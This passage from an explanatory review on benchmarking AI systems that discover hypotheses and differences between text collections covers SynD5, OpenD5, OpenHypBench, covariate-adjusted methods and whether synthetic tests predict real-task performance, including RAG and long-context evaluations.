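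This procedure gives credit for true claims that the evaluator did not plant. Suppose the evaluator planted only the effect of slow delivery, and a system claims that living far from the warehouse makes customers leave. If everyone lived far away, 90% would get slow deliveries, so 37% would leave, compared with 13% if everyone lived nearby. The claim is true and counts towards precision, the share of a system's distinct claims that pass the test. It does not count towards recall, the share of planted mechanisms that the system recovered. A language model makes the final decision on whether a claim that passes the test matches a planted one.

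On SynD5, a judge would also have to decide whether an unplanted answer is relevant to the goal. That question does not arise on OpenHypBench, because the outcome is fixed and every real effect on it is relevant.

Two other benchmarks deal with unplanted answers differently. In *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the problems are small enough for the evaluator to list every hypothesis that fits the observations, so no valid answer is missing from the key. *Before the Action* (2026) has 988 cases taken from documents by human experts, and its main score is based on comparing models' hypotheses in pairs. A good hypothesis can win without repeating the expert's conclusion, but the result depends on a judge's opinion rather than an experiment.

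### When one strong effect dominates the search

A system that has found the strongest effect may keep reporting it in different words. In the shop, it might list slow delivery, then late parcels, then long waits, which all describe the same mechanism. Chen and colleagues see a related pattern in *HypoSpace*. As the number of valid hypotheses grows, models can still give valid answers but repeat themselves more and cover a smaller share of the possibilities.

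*Searching for What Matters* also describes HypAgent, an agent that removes what it has already explained before searching again. Suppose a recent price rise affects half of the shop's customers, regardless of where they live, and makes them 14 points more likely to leave. The table shows how much of the variation in the outcome each variable accounts for, before and after the agent removes the effect of slow delivery.

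| Variable | True effect | Variation explained at first | After removing slow delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow delivery | 30 points | 10.3% | 0% |
| Insurance (decoy) | none | 4.2% | 0% |
| Price rise | 14 points | 2.3% | 2.5% |

At first, the decoy, insurance, looks more important than the price rise. Once the agent subtracts what slow delivery predicts, insurance explains none of the remaining outcome, because it was related to the outcome only through delivery. The price rise then ranks first. To do the subtraction, the agent fits a simple regression of the outcome on the variables in its accepted hypotheses and continues with the residual, the part of the outcome that the regression does not predict.

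In each round, a language model suggests six directions. The agent checks each one on 1,000 rows and keeps the one that explains the largest share of the residual, provided that share is at least 2%. The model then writes code to examine that variable in the full table and turn it into an exact claim. Before accepting the claim, the agent checks whether the effect remains after adjusting for the 12 variables most closely correlated with the proposed cause. This gives the agent a second chance to catch a decoy such as insurance if the decoy comes up before slow delivery does.

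HypAgent had a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.51, for an F1 of 0.49. The best of eight other methods, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, had an F1 of 0.35. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6, so newer models may score higher. Without the removal step, HypAgent produced 68.8% more duplicates and its F1 fell by 0.13. Without the step that turns a direction into an exact claim, its F1 fell by 0.34.

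The agent found a relevant variable for 119 (69.2%) of the 172 planted mechanisms it failed to recover, but it described 87 of them in the wrong form and 32 with the wrong size. It never found the right variable for the other 53. This resembles the result in *HypoBench*, where systems usually found the right features and then misdescribed their effects. The breakdown covers missed mechanisms but not false claims, so it doesn't show how often decoys misled the agent.

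OpenHypBench may also reward guessing. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed mechanisms that it was told to make plausible for the domain, and the systems under test ran on a closely related model. A version of Sonnet that was given summaries and 1,000 rows but could not run any analysis still recovered 33% of the planted mechanisms, although only 18% of its claims were correct. Testing with inverted mechanisms, like the admissions rules in *HypoBench*, would measure how much of that recovery came from prior belief.

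### Differences that hold only within groups

The systems tested on OpenHypBench had trouble with effects that exist only in one subgroup or change direction when groups are combined. Xu and colleagues built their synthetic collections of congressional bills around these two problems. In an example they give from earlier research on political speech, language about national parks helps predict a speaker's party. This makes the subject look partisan, but the link exists largely because some states have much more public land than others. A researcher interested in partisan disagreement would want to compare politicians from similar states.

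The variable that defines the groups, such as state or year, is called a covariate. The researcher has to name it but doesn't need to know what differences to expect within the groups.

In their first test, the differences of interest are rare. Each corpus has 1,200 bills on three government topics and three social topics, and the researcher wants to find differences within the social topics. For example, all the health bills in corpus A might be about mental health and all those in corpus B about the drug industry. At the rarest setting, only 80 bills in corpus A are about mental health, so "is about mental health" has a validity of 80/1,200, or 0.07. Each government difference covers 320 bills in corpus A and has a validity of 0.27. A system that ranks by validity will report the government differences first, even though mental health completely separates the health bills in the two corpora.

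In the second test, the differences reverse over time. There are 3,000 bills, and before 2011 five subjects appear only in corpus A and five others only in corpus B. After 2011 they trade places. If the ten subjects are equally common, the counts for one of them, say mental health, are:

| Period | Bills on mental health in A | Bills on mental health in B | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2011 | 150 of 750 | 0 of 750 | 0.2 |
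| After 2011 | 0 of 750 | 150 of 750 | −0.2 |
| Both periods | 150 of 1,500 | 150 of 1,500 | 0 |

The D5 system's validator would discard "is about mental health" because it is equally common in the two corpora overall. But the corpora differ on it within each period, and a historian may want to know that the direction of the difference changes between periods.

### Demeaning, reweighting and interaction terms

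HypotheSAEs, a method by Movva and colleagues, uses LASSO to choose which text features to describe. LASSO is a form of regression that sets most features' weights to zero and keeps the most useful ones. Xu and colleagues change only this selection step, using three techniques from econometrics.

**Demeaning** removes differences between groups so that only differences within them remain. Suppose the doctor has 100 reports on each drug. Of the patients on drug A, 80 are in hospital and 20 are at home, while for drug B, 20 are in hospital and 80 are at home. Half of the hospital patients and a tenth of those at home mention poor sleep, whichever drug they take. Then 42 reports on drug A and 18 on drug B mention poor sleep, which gives a validity of 0.24 even though the drugs have the same effect.

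Demeaning subtracts the group's average from each value. A hospital patient who mentions poor sleep gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and one who doesn't gets −0.5. The method treats the drug the same way. If drug A counts as 1 and drug B as 0, the hospital average is 0.8, so a hospital patient on drug A gets 0.2 and one on drug B gets −0.8. After demeaning, poor sleep and the choice of drug are uncorrelated, so LASSO has no basis for selecting poor sleep.

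**Reweighting** keeps large groups from dominating small ones by weighting each text in inverse proportion to the size of its group. In the test with rare differences, each social topic forms a group of 400 bills and all the government bills form one group of 1,200, so each health bill counts three times as much as a government bill. Mental health then stands out because it accounts for the whole difference between the corpora in its group, while the difference in the government group is split among three subjects.

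**Interaction terms** let a feature have a different effect in each group. For each feature, the method adds a second column containing the feature multiplied by the covariate. For the bills in the table above, this column would be 1 for mental health bills from before 2011 and 0 for all others. In a simple linear model, mental health gets a weight of −5/9, which is its effect after 2011, and the new column gets +10/9. Adding the two gives +5/9, the effect before 2011. Xu and colleagues rank each feature by its largest weight, alone or combined with a covariate, so the method can now select mental health.

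Demeaning can't reveal this reversal because it combines the effects from the two periods into one weight, where they still cancel. But with 512 features and three covariates, interaction terms add 1,536 columns. Most of these columns are almost entirely zeros, and the weights become unreliable when a group is small.

### What the experiments found

The table shows how closely each method's answers matched the planted ones, both in wording and in which texts they fit (F1). Scores are averages over ten runs, and those for rare differences use the rarest setting.

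| Method | Rare: wording | Rare: F1 | Reversed: wording | Reversed: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 0.067 | 0.090 | 0.210 | 0.269 |
| Direct prompting with covariates | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.224 | 0.325 |
| LASSO without covariates | 0.393 | 0.230 | 0.484 | 0.362 |
| Demeaning | 0.517 | 0.378 | 0.454 | 0.398 |
| Demeaning and reweighting | 0.730 | 0.534 | 0.448 | 0.335 |
| Interaction terms | 0.357 | 0.211 | 0.600 | 0.576 |

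Each approach worked on the problem it was meant for and gave no significant improvement on the other. When differences were rare, combining demeaning and reweighting matched the oracle control's wording score of 0.723, but the combination's F1 was still well below the oracle's 0.684. A researcher who doesn't know whether effects reverse has to look at the figures for each group before choosing an approach. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work that suggests reversals are rare in practice.

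Direct prompting did worst in both tests. In the version with covariates, the prompt included each text's group and told GPT-4.1 to look for patterns that were strong either overall or within a group. This did not consistently help with 25, 50 or 100 texts from each corpus, and neither did switching to the newer GPT-5.4.

The relevant texts were probably in the model's prompt. With 100 bills per corpus, a typical prompt in the reversal test would contain about ten mental health bills from corpus A, all from before 2011, and about ten from corpus B, all from after 2011. But to find the pattern, the model would have to keep count of many subjects across two periods and two corpora at once, which a regression does easily.

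The comparison in the test with rare differences was harsh, however, because the model got no credit for reporting the government differences, which its instructions allowed. Xu and colleagues did not test a prompt that said the user was interested in social policy. Their results therefore show that labelling the groups is not enough, but not that a plainly stated goal would have failed.

### Whether the goal belongs in the prompt or in the statistics

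A goal belongs in the prompt when someone can tell whether an answer meets it just by reading the answer. For example, a reader can see without counting anything that "is in English" is not a topic.

Statistical adjustment can't replace the prompt in SynD5. Covariate methods need some overlap between the corpora, which SynD5's distractor removes by design. If every text in corpus A is in English and every text in corpus B is in French, an evaluator can't compare the corpora within a language, because no language has texts from both. Demeaning the corpus labels within each language would turn them all into zero.

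A goal should be applied through the statistics when it specifies which texts to compare. Suppose poor sleep is common in reports from drug A's patients only because more of them are in hospital. "Mentions poor sleep" sounds like a plausible side effect, and its wording doesn't reveal the confound. The system has to compare hospital patients with other hospital patients, and there are usually far too many reports to fit in one prompt.

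Many real requests contain both kinds of instruction. If the doctor wants to know how side effects differ among patients in the same setting, "side effects" should go in the prompt and "in the same setting" in the regression. Xu and colleagues divided the work in much the same way. They used the regression to handle the groups. In the prompt for putting the selected features into words, they specified that each feature should describe a specific aspect of a bill and gave "is about healthcare" as an example.

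The statistical part works only for covariates that the researcher has thought of and can measure, and an omitted covariate can still distort the result. Groups that are too narrow leave too few texts to compare. If the reports don't state where a patient was treated, a language model may be able to infer it from the text. Xu and colleagues used a model in this way to separate congressional speeches that discussed policy from those that were only procedural. Mistakes in such labels put texts in the wrong groups, so the regression compares patients from different settings.

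## Predicting performance on real, open-ended tasks

A doctor choosing between two systems for comparing drug reports wants to know whether the one with the higher SynD5 score will also do better on the reports. Predictive validity is how well benchmark scores forecast performance on the real tasks of interest. Despite the name, it is unrelated to V, which describes a single predicate. An evaluator estimates predictive validity by running several systems on both the benchmark and a sample of real tasks, then checking how closely the two sets of scores agree.

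People draw conclusions of different strengths from benchmark scores. The weakest is that a component helps, for instance that stating the goal improves a system's answers. This holds for real tasks if the component improves results there too. A stronger conclusion is that one system is better than another, which requires the benchmark and the real tasks to rank systems in the same order. The strongest is that a system will be useful to a given degree, such as giving a good answer half the time. If three systems score 90%, 80% and 70% on a benchmark and 40%, 30% and 20% on real tasks, the benchmark ranks them correctly but overstates how well each performs on real tasks by 50 percentage points.

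### Does stating the goal help on real problems?

Zhong and colleagues spent nine months collecting the 675 problems in OpenD5, the realistic counterpart to SynD5. They read survey papers, course materials and a decade of conference proceedings, and looked through public datasets. Of the problems, 278 come from the social sciences, 169 from the humanities, 131 from machine learning, 87 from business and 10 from health. One problem compares policy statements from the Trump and Obama administrations. Others compare Drake's lyrics with Kanye West's, or doctors' notes on patients with and without pneumonia. Zhong and colleagues wrote the goals themselves by guessing what experts in each field would want to know, and they acknowledge that some guesses may be wrong.

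To test the effect of the goal, they drew 100 problems with different goals. For each problem, they randomly chose two suggestions that text-davinci-003 had made with the goal and two made without it, 400 in all. Three authors graded each suggestion's relevance from 0 to 2 without knowing whether the model had seen the goal. They agreed only moderately, but each gave clearly higher grades to suggestions made with the goal. Crowd workers and three language models then graded the same suggestions.

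| Graders | Mean relevance with the goal | Without the goal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three authors | 1.68 | 1.20 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4 | 1.49 | 1.12 | 0.37 |
| Claude v1.3 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| Crowd workers | 1.56 | 1.44 | 0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.05 | 0.94 | 0.11 |

The difference always goes in the same direction, but it is four times as large in the authors' grades as in the crowd workers'. The crowd workers' smaller difference is weak evidence that the goal barely matters, because their grades had almost no correlation with the authors', and careless grading pulls two averages together. But the authors had written the goals and knew what they meant by them, which an outside user might not.

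The SynD5 result is in the same direction. In its closest comparison, with the same proposer and no validator, 4% of suggestions were correct with the goal and 1% without it. Together, the two datasets suggest that stating the goal helps, at least for text-davinci-003.

SynD5 and OpenD5 measure slightly different things, though, because a correct answer on SynD5 has to be true of the texts, while the graders on OpenD5 assumed that every suggestion was true. A proposer could suggest "mentions nausea" without reading the drug reports and get full marks for relevance. Suggestions were also graded for novelty (how hard they would be to think of in five minutes without seeing the texts) and significance (how much the user would gain from learning them). When the proposer was given the goal, novelty rose from 0.97 to 1.24 and significance from 1.05 to 1.56. But an unusual side effect that the model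 had made up could score well on all three measures.

### Ranking systems and judging their usefulness

Results on OpenD5 don't show whether SynD5 ranks systems correctly, because people graded suggestions from only one proposer. A direct test would run about a dozen systems on both datasets, have people check the validity and relevance of each system's answers on OpenD5, and compare the two rankings. No such study seems to exist. At the price Zhong and colleagues paid to check 21 predicates, checking 50 answers from each of 12 systems would cost about $43,000.

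There is even less evidence about how useful the D5 system would be. It produced 3,296 discoveries on OpenD5, and Zhong and colleagues picked 21 for crowd workers to check, choosing ones that were relevant, needed no expert knowledge and seemed likely to pass a significance test with fewer than 200 texts. Thirteen passed, at a threshold that should let through less than one false discovery in ten. Because the 21 were picked partly for their chance of passing, the 62% pass rate can't be used to estimate how many of the other 3,275 would pass.

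Some of the thirteen discoveries are also more interesting than others. In speeches about immigrants, Obama argued for fair treatment more often than Trump did, and Trump more often referred to illegal immigrants as criminals. Tweets by bots mentioned business or finance more often than tweets by people. The system also found the obvious result that news headlines discussed the coronavirus more in 2020 than in 2019.

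### What real problems add

Real differences can be far weaker than planted ones. According to the crowd workers, the thirteen confirmed discoveries had validities of 0.03 to 0.21, averaging about 0.12. In SynD5, the planted answer has a validity of at least 0.6 if the leftover texts have unrelated topics.

Suppose 15% of the reports on drug A and 5% of those on drug B mention dizziness. If the proposer's prompt contains 25 random reports on each drug, it will typically include about four mentions for A and one for B. In about one prompt in six, A will have no more mentions than B. The D5 system compensates by trying many samples and testing each suggestion on thousands of texts. SynD5 barely tests this ability because its corpora have only ten texts each.

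In one small example, the validator ranked the thirteen discoveries fairly well but overestimated every one. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the crowd workers' estimates and averaged 0.29.

Real goals are also vaguer. A SynD5 goal names one dimension, such as topic, whereas an airline may want to know what stands out to its customers. That could be the staff, the fees, the legroom or something the airline has never considered. Several answers may also be right at once. For example, low-rated reviews might more often contain complaints about both hidden fees and carry-on charges. The airline would want to know about both, but finding the second does not improve a system's validity or relevance scores, which apply to one predicate at a time.

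Some answers need an expert to check them. Anyone can tell whether a text is about sports, but Zhong and colleagues doubt that people without legal training could reliably judge whether a contract contains an irrevocable licence grant.

Users often also want to know why a difference exists. When people described happy moments, women mentioned children or family more often than men did. Family may play a larger part in women's relationships, or women may mention other people more often in general. In SynD5, a difference in topic has no deeper explanation, because the evaluator put it there.

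Some true answers are much more useful than others. A retailer reading bad reviews can act on "says the wrench is missing" but can do little with a complaint that the company released a bad product. SynD5, however, gives the same credit for every planted topic.

### Asking specialists

OpenD5's graders had no special expertise in most of its fields, but Xu and colleagues asked specialists to judge their method for comparing texts within groups. On synthetic collections, the version with demeaning and reweighting recovered rare differences much better than ordinary LASSO. Xu and colleagues then ran both methods on two real collections.

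One dataset consists of speeches from the US Congress of 2005 to 2007, and the aim was to describe how Republicans and Democrats differ while accounting for the mix of policy discussion and procedural talk. The other consists of transcripts of maths lessons, and the aim was to describe how teachers who deal well with students' mistakes differ from those who don't, while accounting for how well they manage behaviour.

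Each method produced ten hypotheses per collection. Xu and colleagues matched the hypotheses that meant roughly the same thing and compared ratings for the rest, which were two from each method for Congress and three from each for the lessons. Two specialists per collection gave these ratings, from 1 to 5, without knowing which method had produced each hypothesis. They first rated how helpful each hypothesis was, then whether it helped to see the figures broken down by group, such as policy speeches and procedural ones.

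| Collection | Helpfulness, LASSO | Helpfulness, new method | Value of breakdown, LASSO | Value of breakdown, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | 2.75 | 3.25 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| Maths lessons | 2.33 | 3.00 | 2.33 | 3.50 |
| Both | 2.50 | 3.10 | 2.40 | 2.70 |

The helpfulness ratings favor the same method as the synthetic test. However, each overall average comes from ten ratings, so it would move by 0.1 if one specialist changed one rating by a point. The comparison also leaves out the hypotheses that matched between the two methods. If the specialists found those equally helpful, the two methods' averages over a full list of ten would differ by only 0.1 for Congress and 0.2 for the lessons.

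For Congress, by contrast, the breakdown into policy and procedure added little, because the new method's two hypotheses were about border security and the strength of the economy, which are obviously matters of policy. The synthetic test didn't reveal this, because Xu and colleagues built it so that the groups mattered.

### Generated questions and real questions

Researchers have measured predictive validity more directly for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system searches a collection of documents for relevant passages, and a language model then writes an answer from them. Developers often test these systems on questions that another model generated from the same documents.

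In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) tested whether RAG systems rank in the same order on generated questions as on questions written by people. They used two public collections based on Wikipedia and two from a software company, each with about 100 human questions and 100 written by GPT-4o. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs ranked in the same order on both sets of questions minus the share ranked in opposite orders. Four systems form six pairs, so if one pair is ranked differently, tau is 5/6 − 1/6, or about 0.67.

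In one experiment, the four systems differed only in how they retrieved passages, for example in whether they used one, five or ten. When van Elburg and colleagues scored answers with BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference, tau averaged 0.84 across the collections. It averaged 0.67 with two other measures. This is good agreement, but the ranking was easy to reproduce because systems that retrieved more passages generally did better on both kinds of question.

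The other experiment kept retrieval fixed and compared five language models that wrote the answers. The rankings often disagreed, and some values of tau were negative. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the generated questions were simpler and allowed fewer valid answers, which matters more when the models write in different styles. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage because it had written the questions and was one of the five models compared.

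Even for retrieval, context precision, which checks whether the most relevant passages come first, showed almost no agreement between generated and human questions, with an average tau of 0.08. The top passage was usually enough to answer a generated question but often not enough for a human one. The systems also scored consistently higher on the generated questions, so those scores would have been poor forecasts of how well the systems would answer people.

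*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) reports a case where generated questions also gave a misleading measure of retrieval. The study tested a chatbot for students at Warsaw University of Technology, using 1,851 generated questions and 322 that 89 students had submitted in a survey. One generated question was about the administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester, whereas students wrote things like "Timetable?"

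The table shows how often the correct source was among the first five results. The chatbot could search by meaning alone or by both meaning and keywords, using one of two databases.

| Search method | Generated questions | Students' questions | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning (ChromaDB) | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 |
| Meaning (Qdrant) | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 |
| Meaning and keywords (Qdrant) | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 |

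A developer who had only the generated questions would pick the slowest method, with no benefit to students. Keywords help with a question of 16 words, the average length of the generated ones, but not with one of seven words. Kucia and Gawlik call the change in results an inverted ranking. But on the students' questions, the best method found the source for 90 of 165 and the other two for 87 each, a gap that could easily be chance. It is safer to say that keyword search lost its advantage.

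Only 165 of the students' questions (51%) had a fixed source to find. The rest needed live or personal information, or were too vague. A good chatbot should recognise such questions, but a test can't check this if a model generated every question from a document that answers it.

Real questions have a weakness too, because a system can sometimes do well on them without reading them. The students asked about a few pages so often that a system that always returned the five most popular pages would find the right source 54.5% of the time, which equals the best search method. On the generated questions, the same strategy works only 23.3% of the time.

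### Finding a fact in a long document

Work on long documents compares many more models. In a popular synthetic test, called needle-in-a-haystack, the model must recall a fact hidden in a long essay. *HELMET* (2024) evaluated 59 models on synthetic and realistic tasks to see how the results correlate, which earlier work on synthetic tests had not studied. *Uncertainty-gated selection for block-sparse attention* (2026) cites *HELMET* as showing that synthetic recall tests do not predict performance on real tasks.

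One reason is that many of these tests have become too easy to distinguish between methods. *CoPE* (2026), a study of ways to adapt models to longer texts, reports near-perfect scores for every method on two recall tests, at lengths from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The same methods differed significantly on real tasks. On a third synthetic test, which involved looking up numbers, every method stayed near 35% from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, so the test was of little use for measuring the effect of length.

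Most tasks also require more than recalling a fact. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) took short problems in maths, question answering and coding, and added irrelevant text between the evidence and the question. All five models did substantially worse on the longer versions, even when they could repeat the evidence word for word.

Some synthetic tests do much better. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) presents one built from fictional biographies, in which the facts the model must find are a natural part of the text. Across 12 models, its scores correlated more strongly with those on HELMET's realistic tasks (0.853) than with those on RULER, another synthetic test (0.559). These estimates are rough because they come from only 12 models, and a 95% interval for the higher figure runs from about 0.55 to 0.96.

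*A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.95 between its own version of the needle test and average performance on real benchmarks. The correlation was 0.94 for a test of resistance to interference, but only 0.70 and 0.17 for two existing synthetic tests. These high correlations may partly reflect general ability, since a strong model tends to beat a weak one at most things. The tests may therefore be less helpful for choosing between two similar models. But general ability can't be the whole explanation, because then the test at 0.17 would have had a higher correlation too.

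Generated text alone therefore doesn't make SynD5 a poor predictor. Someone would have to test SynD5 itself, because a good result for another synthetic benchmark wouldn't show that SynD5 predicts well.

### When a failure is informative

A diagnostic test can be worth running even if it doesn't predict performance on real tasks. Developers can run SynD5 after every change to a system, at little cost, and compare the results with earlier ones. They can also remove the goal or the validator and see how the score changes. With real collections, they would need people to check the answers each time.

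Generated tests can also reveal differences between systems that human-written tests miss. *CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) generates questions of varied type and difficulty from a company's documents, including ambiguous questions and ones that the documents can't answer. On a collection of company policies, the human-written questions did little to distinguish the search systems, because every system tested found all the required documents for 91% of them. The same was true for only 12% of the generated questions.

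Sharma and colleagues also compared three Claude models in pairs. The model they expected to be stronger won by more than chance would explain in all 12 comparisons on the generated questions, but in only 4 of 12 on human questions. They assumed the expected order was correct and did not test it. The result shows that the generated questions separate the models, which is necessary for a good forecast, but not that users would notice the same differences.

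The best argument for an easy test is that failing it is more informative than passing it. A system that can't tell sports from art in twenty short texts is unlikely to find a subtle side effect in thousands of reports, though a system that passes may still miss it.

Suppose half of all systems would be useful to the doctor. Useful systems pass the easy test 95% of the time, and useless ones 60%. If a system passes, the chance that it is useful rises from 50% to only 61%. If it fails, the chance falls to 11%.

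This reasoning assumes that useful systems rarely fail, which may not hold if the texts are strange. Suppose the test is full of odd combinations, such as Korean scripture about college rankings, and these cause 30% of the systems that would otherwise pass to fail, regardless of usefulness. A pass is as informative as before, but a system that fails now has a 37% chance of being useful, so the doctor would have much less reason to reject it.

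Artificial texts do seem to cause failures. GPT-4 was about twice as accurate on the newspaper version of SynD5 as on the generated texts, although the labels and languages also differed. In the study by Kucia and Gawlik, the search did better on students' questions than on generated ones in only one large category, class schedules. The students used broad keywords that matched the main schedule page, while the generated questions were needlessly complicated.

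An evaluator can investigate the failures by giving the problems to people who read both languages, or by rebuilding them from human-written texts. If a system still names the location when asked how two sets of newspaper articles differ in topic, artificial writing did not cause the error. If it fails only on the generated texts, the evaluator can simplify them one feature at a time, for instance by replacing scripture with plain prose.

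Artificial texts can also make a test easier to pass. A model asked to write about recruiting athletes may mention coaches and scouts in every text, whereas a real article might mention a transfer only briefly. Passing a test made of such texts would be even weaker evidence that a system can handle the doctor's reports.

### Starting from real data

Some benchmarks from 2026 keep a known answer but take more of their material from the real world. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (Xie, Long and colleagues, 2026) argues that synthetic data simplify what scientists observe, while real datasets rarely come with a fully known mechanism. Its benchmark, MechHypoBench, takes mechanisms from published papers and plants them in real datasets from other sources.

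A mechanism might describe how the concentration of a chemical affects a reaction, depending on the state of the catalyst, its earlier treatment and the stage of the reaction. Xie and colleagues find a dataset whose columns can stand in for these four variables, even if it comes from another field. They use the mechanism to compute a new outcome for each row and add noise. The evaluator therefore knows what produces the outcome, but the dataset still determines which conditions occur together and how often.

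An AI agent analyses the data and explains in its own words how the outcome arises. A separate language model, which sees the explanation but not the data, predicts whether the outcome would rise, fall or stay the same in hidden comparisons where one condition changes. The score is the share of correct predictions, so no judge has to decide whether two explanations mean the same thing.

| Explanation | 120 easy tasks | 180 hard tasks |
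|---|---|---|
| True mechanism with equations | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| True mechanism in words | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| Best agent (Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol) | 64.9% | 50.8% |
| Mismatched explanation | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| No explanation | 16.7% | 16.8% |

In the hard tasks, as in SynD5, the obvious pattern is misleading, and a simple method that looks at each condition separately gets at least six of ten comparisons wrong. In a smaller test with 40 tasks, giving two agents a summary of how the outcome varied across conditions raised their scores by 10 points. The summary contained no new data, so the agents had evidently overlooked evidence they already had.

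MechHypoBench is still partly artificial, because nobody observed the outcomes. Xie and colleagues also replace specialist terms in the data so that agents can't rely on remembered papers. This makes the test fairer, but a scientist would normally want an agent to use what it knows about the field.

*Before the Action* builds its cases from research papers, accident investigations and other expert documents, with nothing planted in them. One AI agent removes the conclusions, and another checks that the remaining facts don't give them away. Human specialists reviewed 60 of the cases and approved 92%.

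The pairwise comparisons also included the hypotheses from the original documents, presented anonymously. These came fourth, winning 58% of the time, while the top three models each won about 71%. The models may have suggested better lines of investigation, or their proposals may only have looked more thorough. The paper reports strong agreement between the model judge's rankings and those of human experts, but experts can also prefer a convincing hypothesis that turns out to be wrong. For the accident cases, an evaluator could also count how often each system's proposals included the cause that investigators eventually established.
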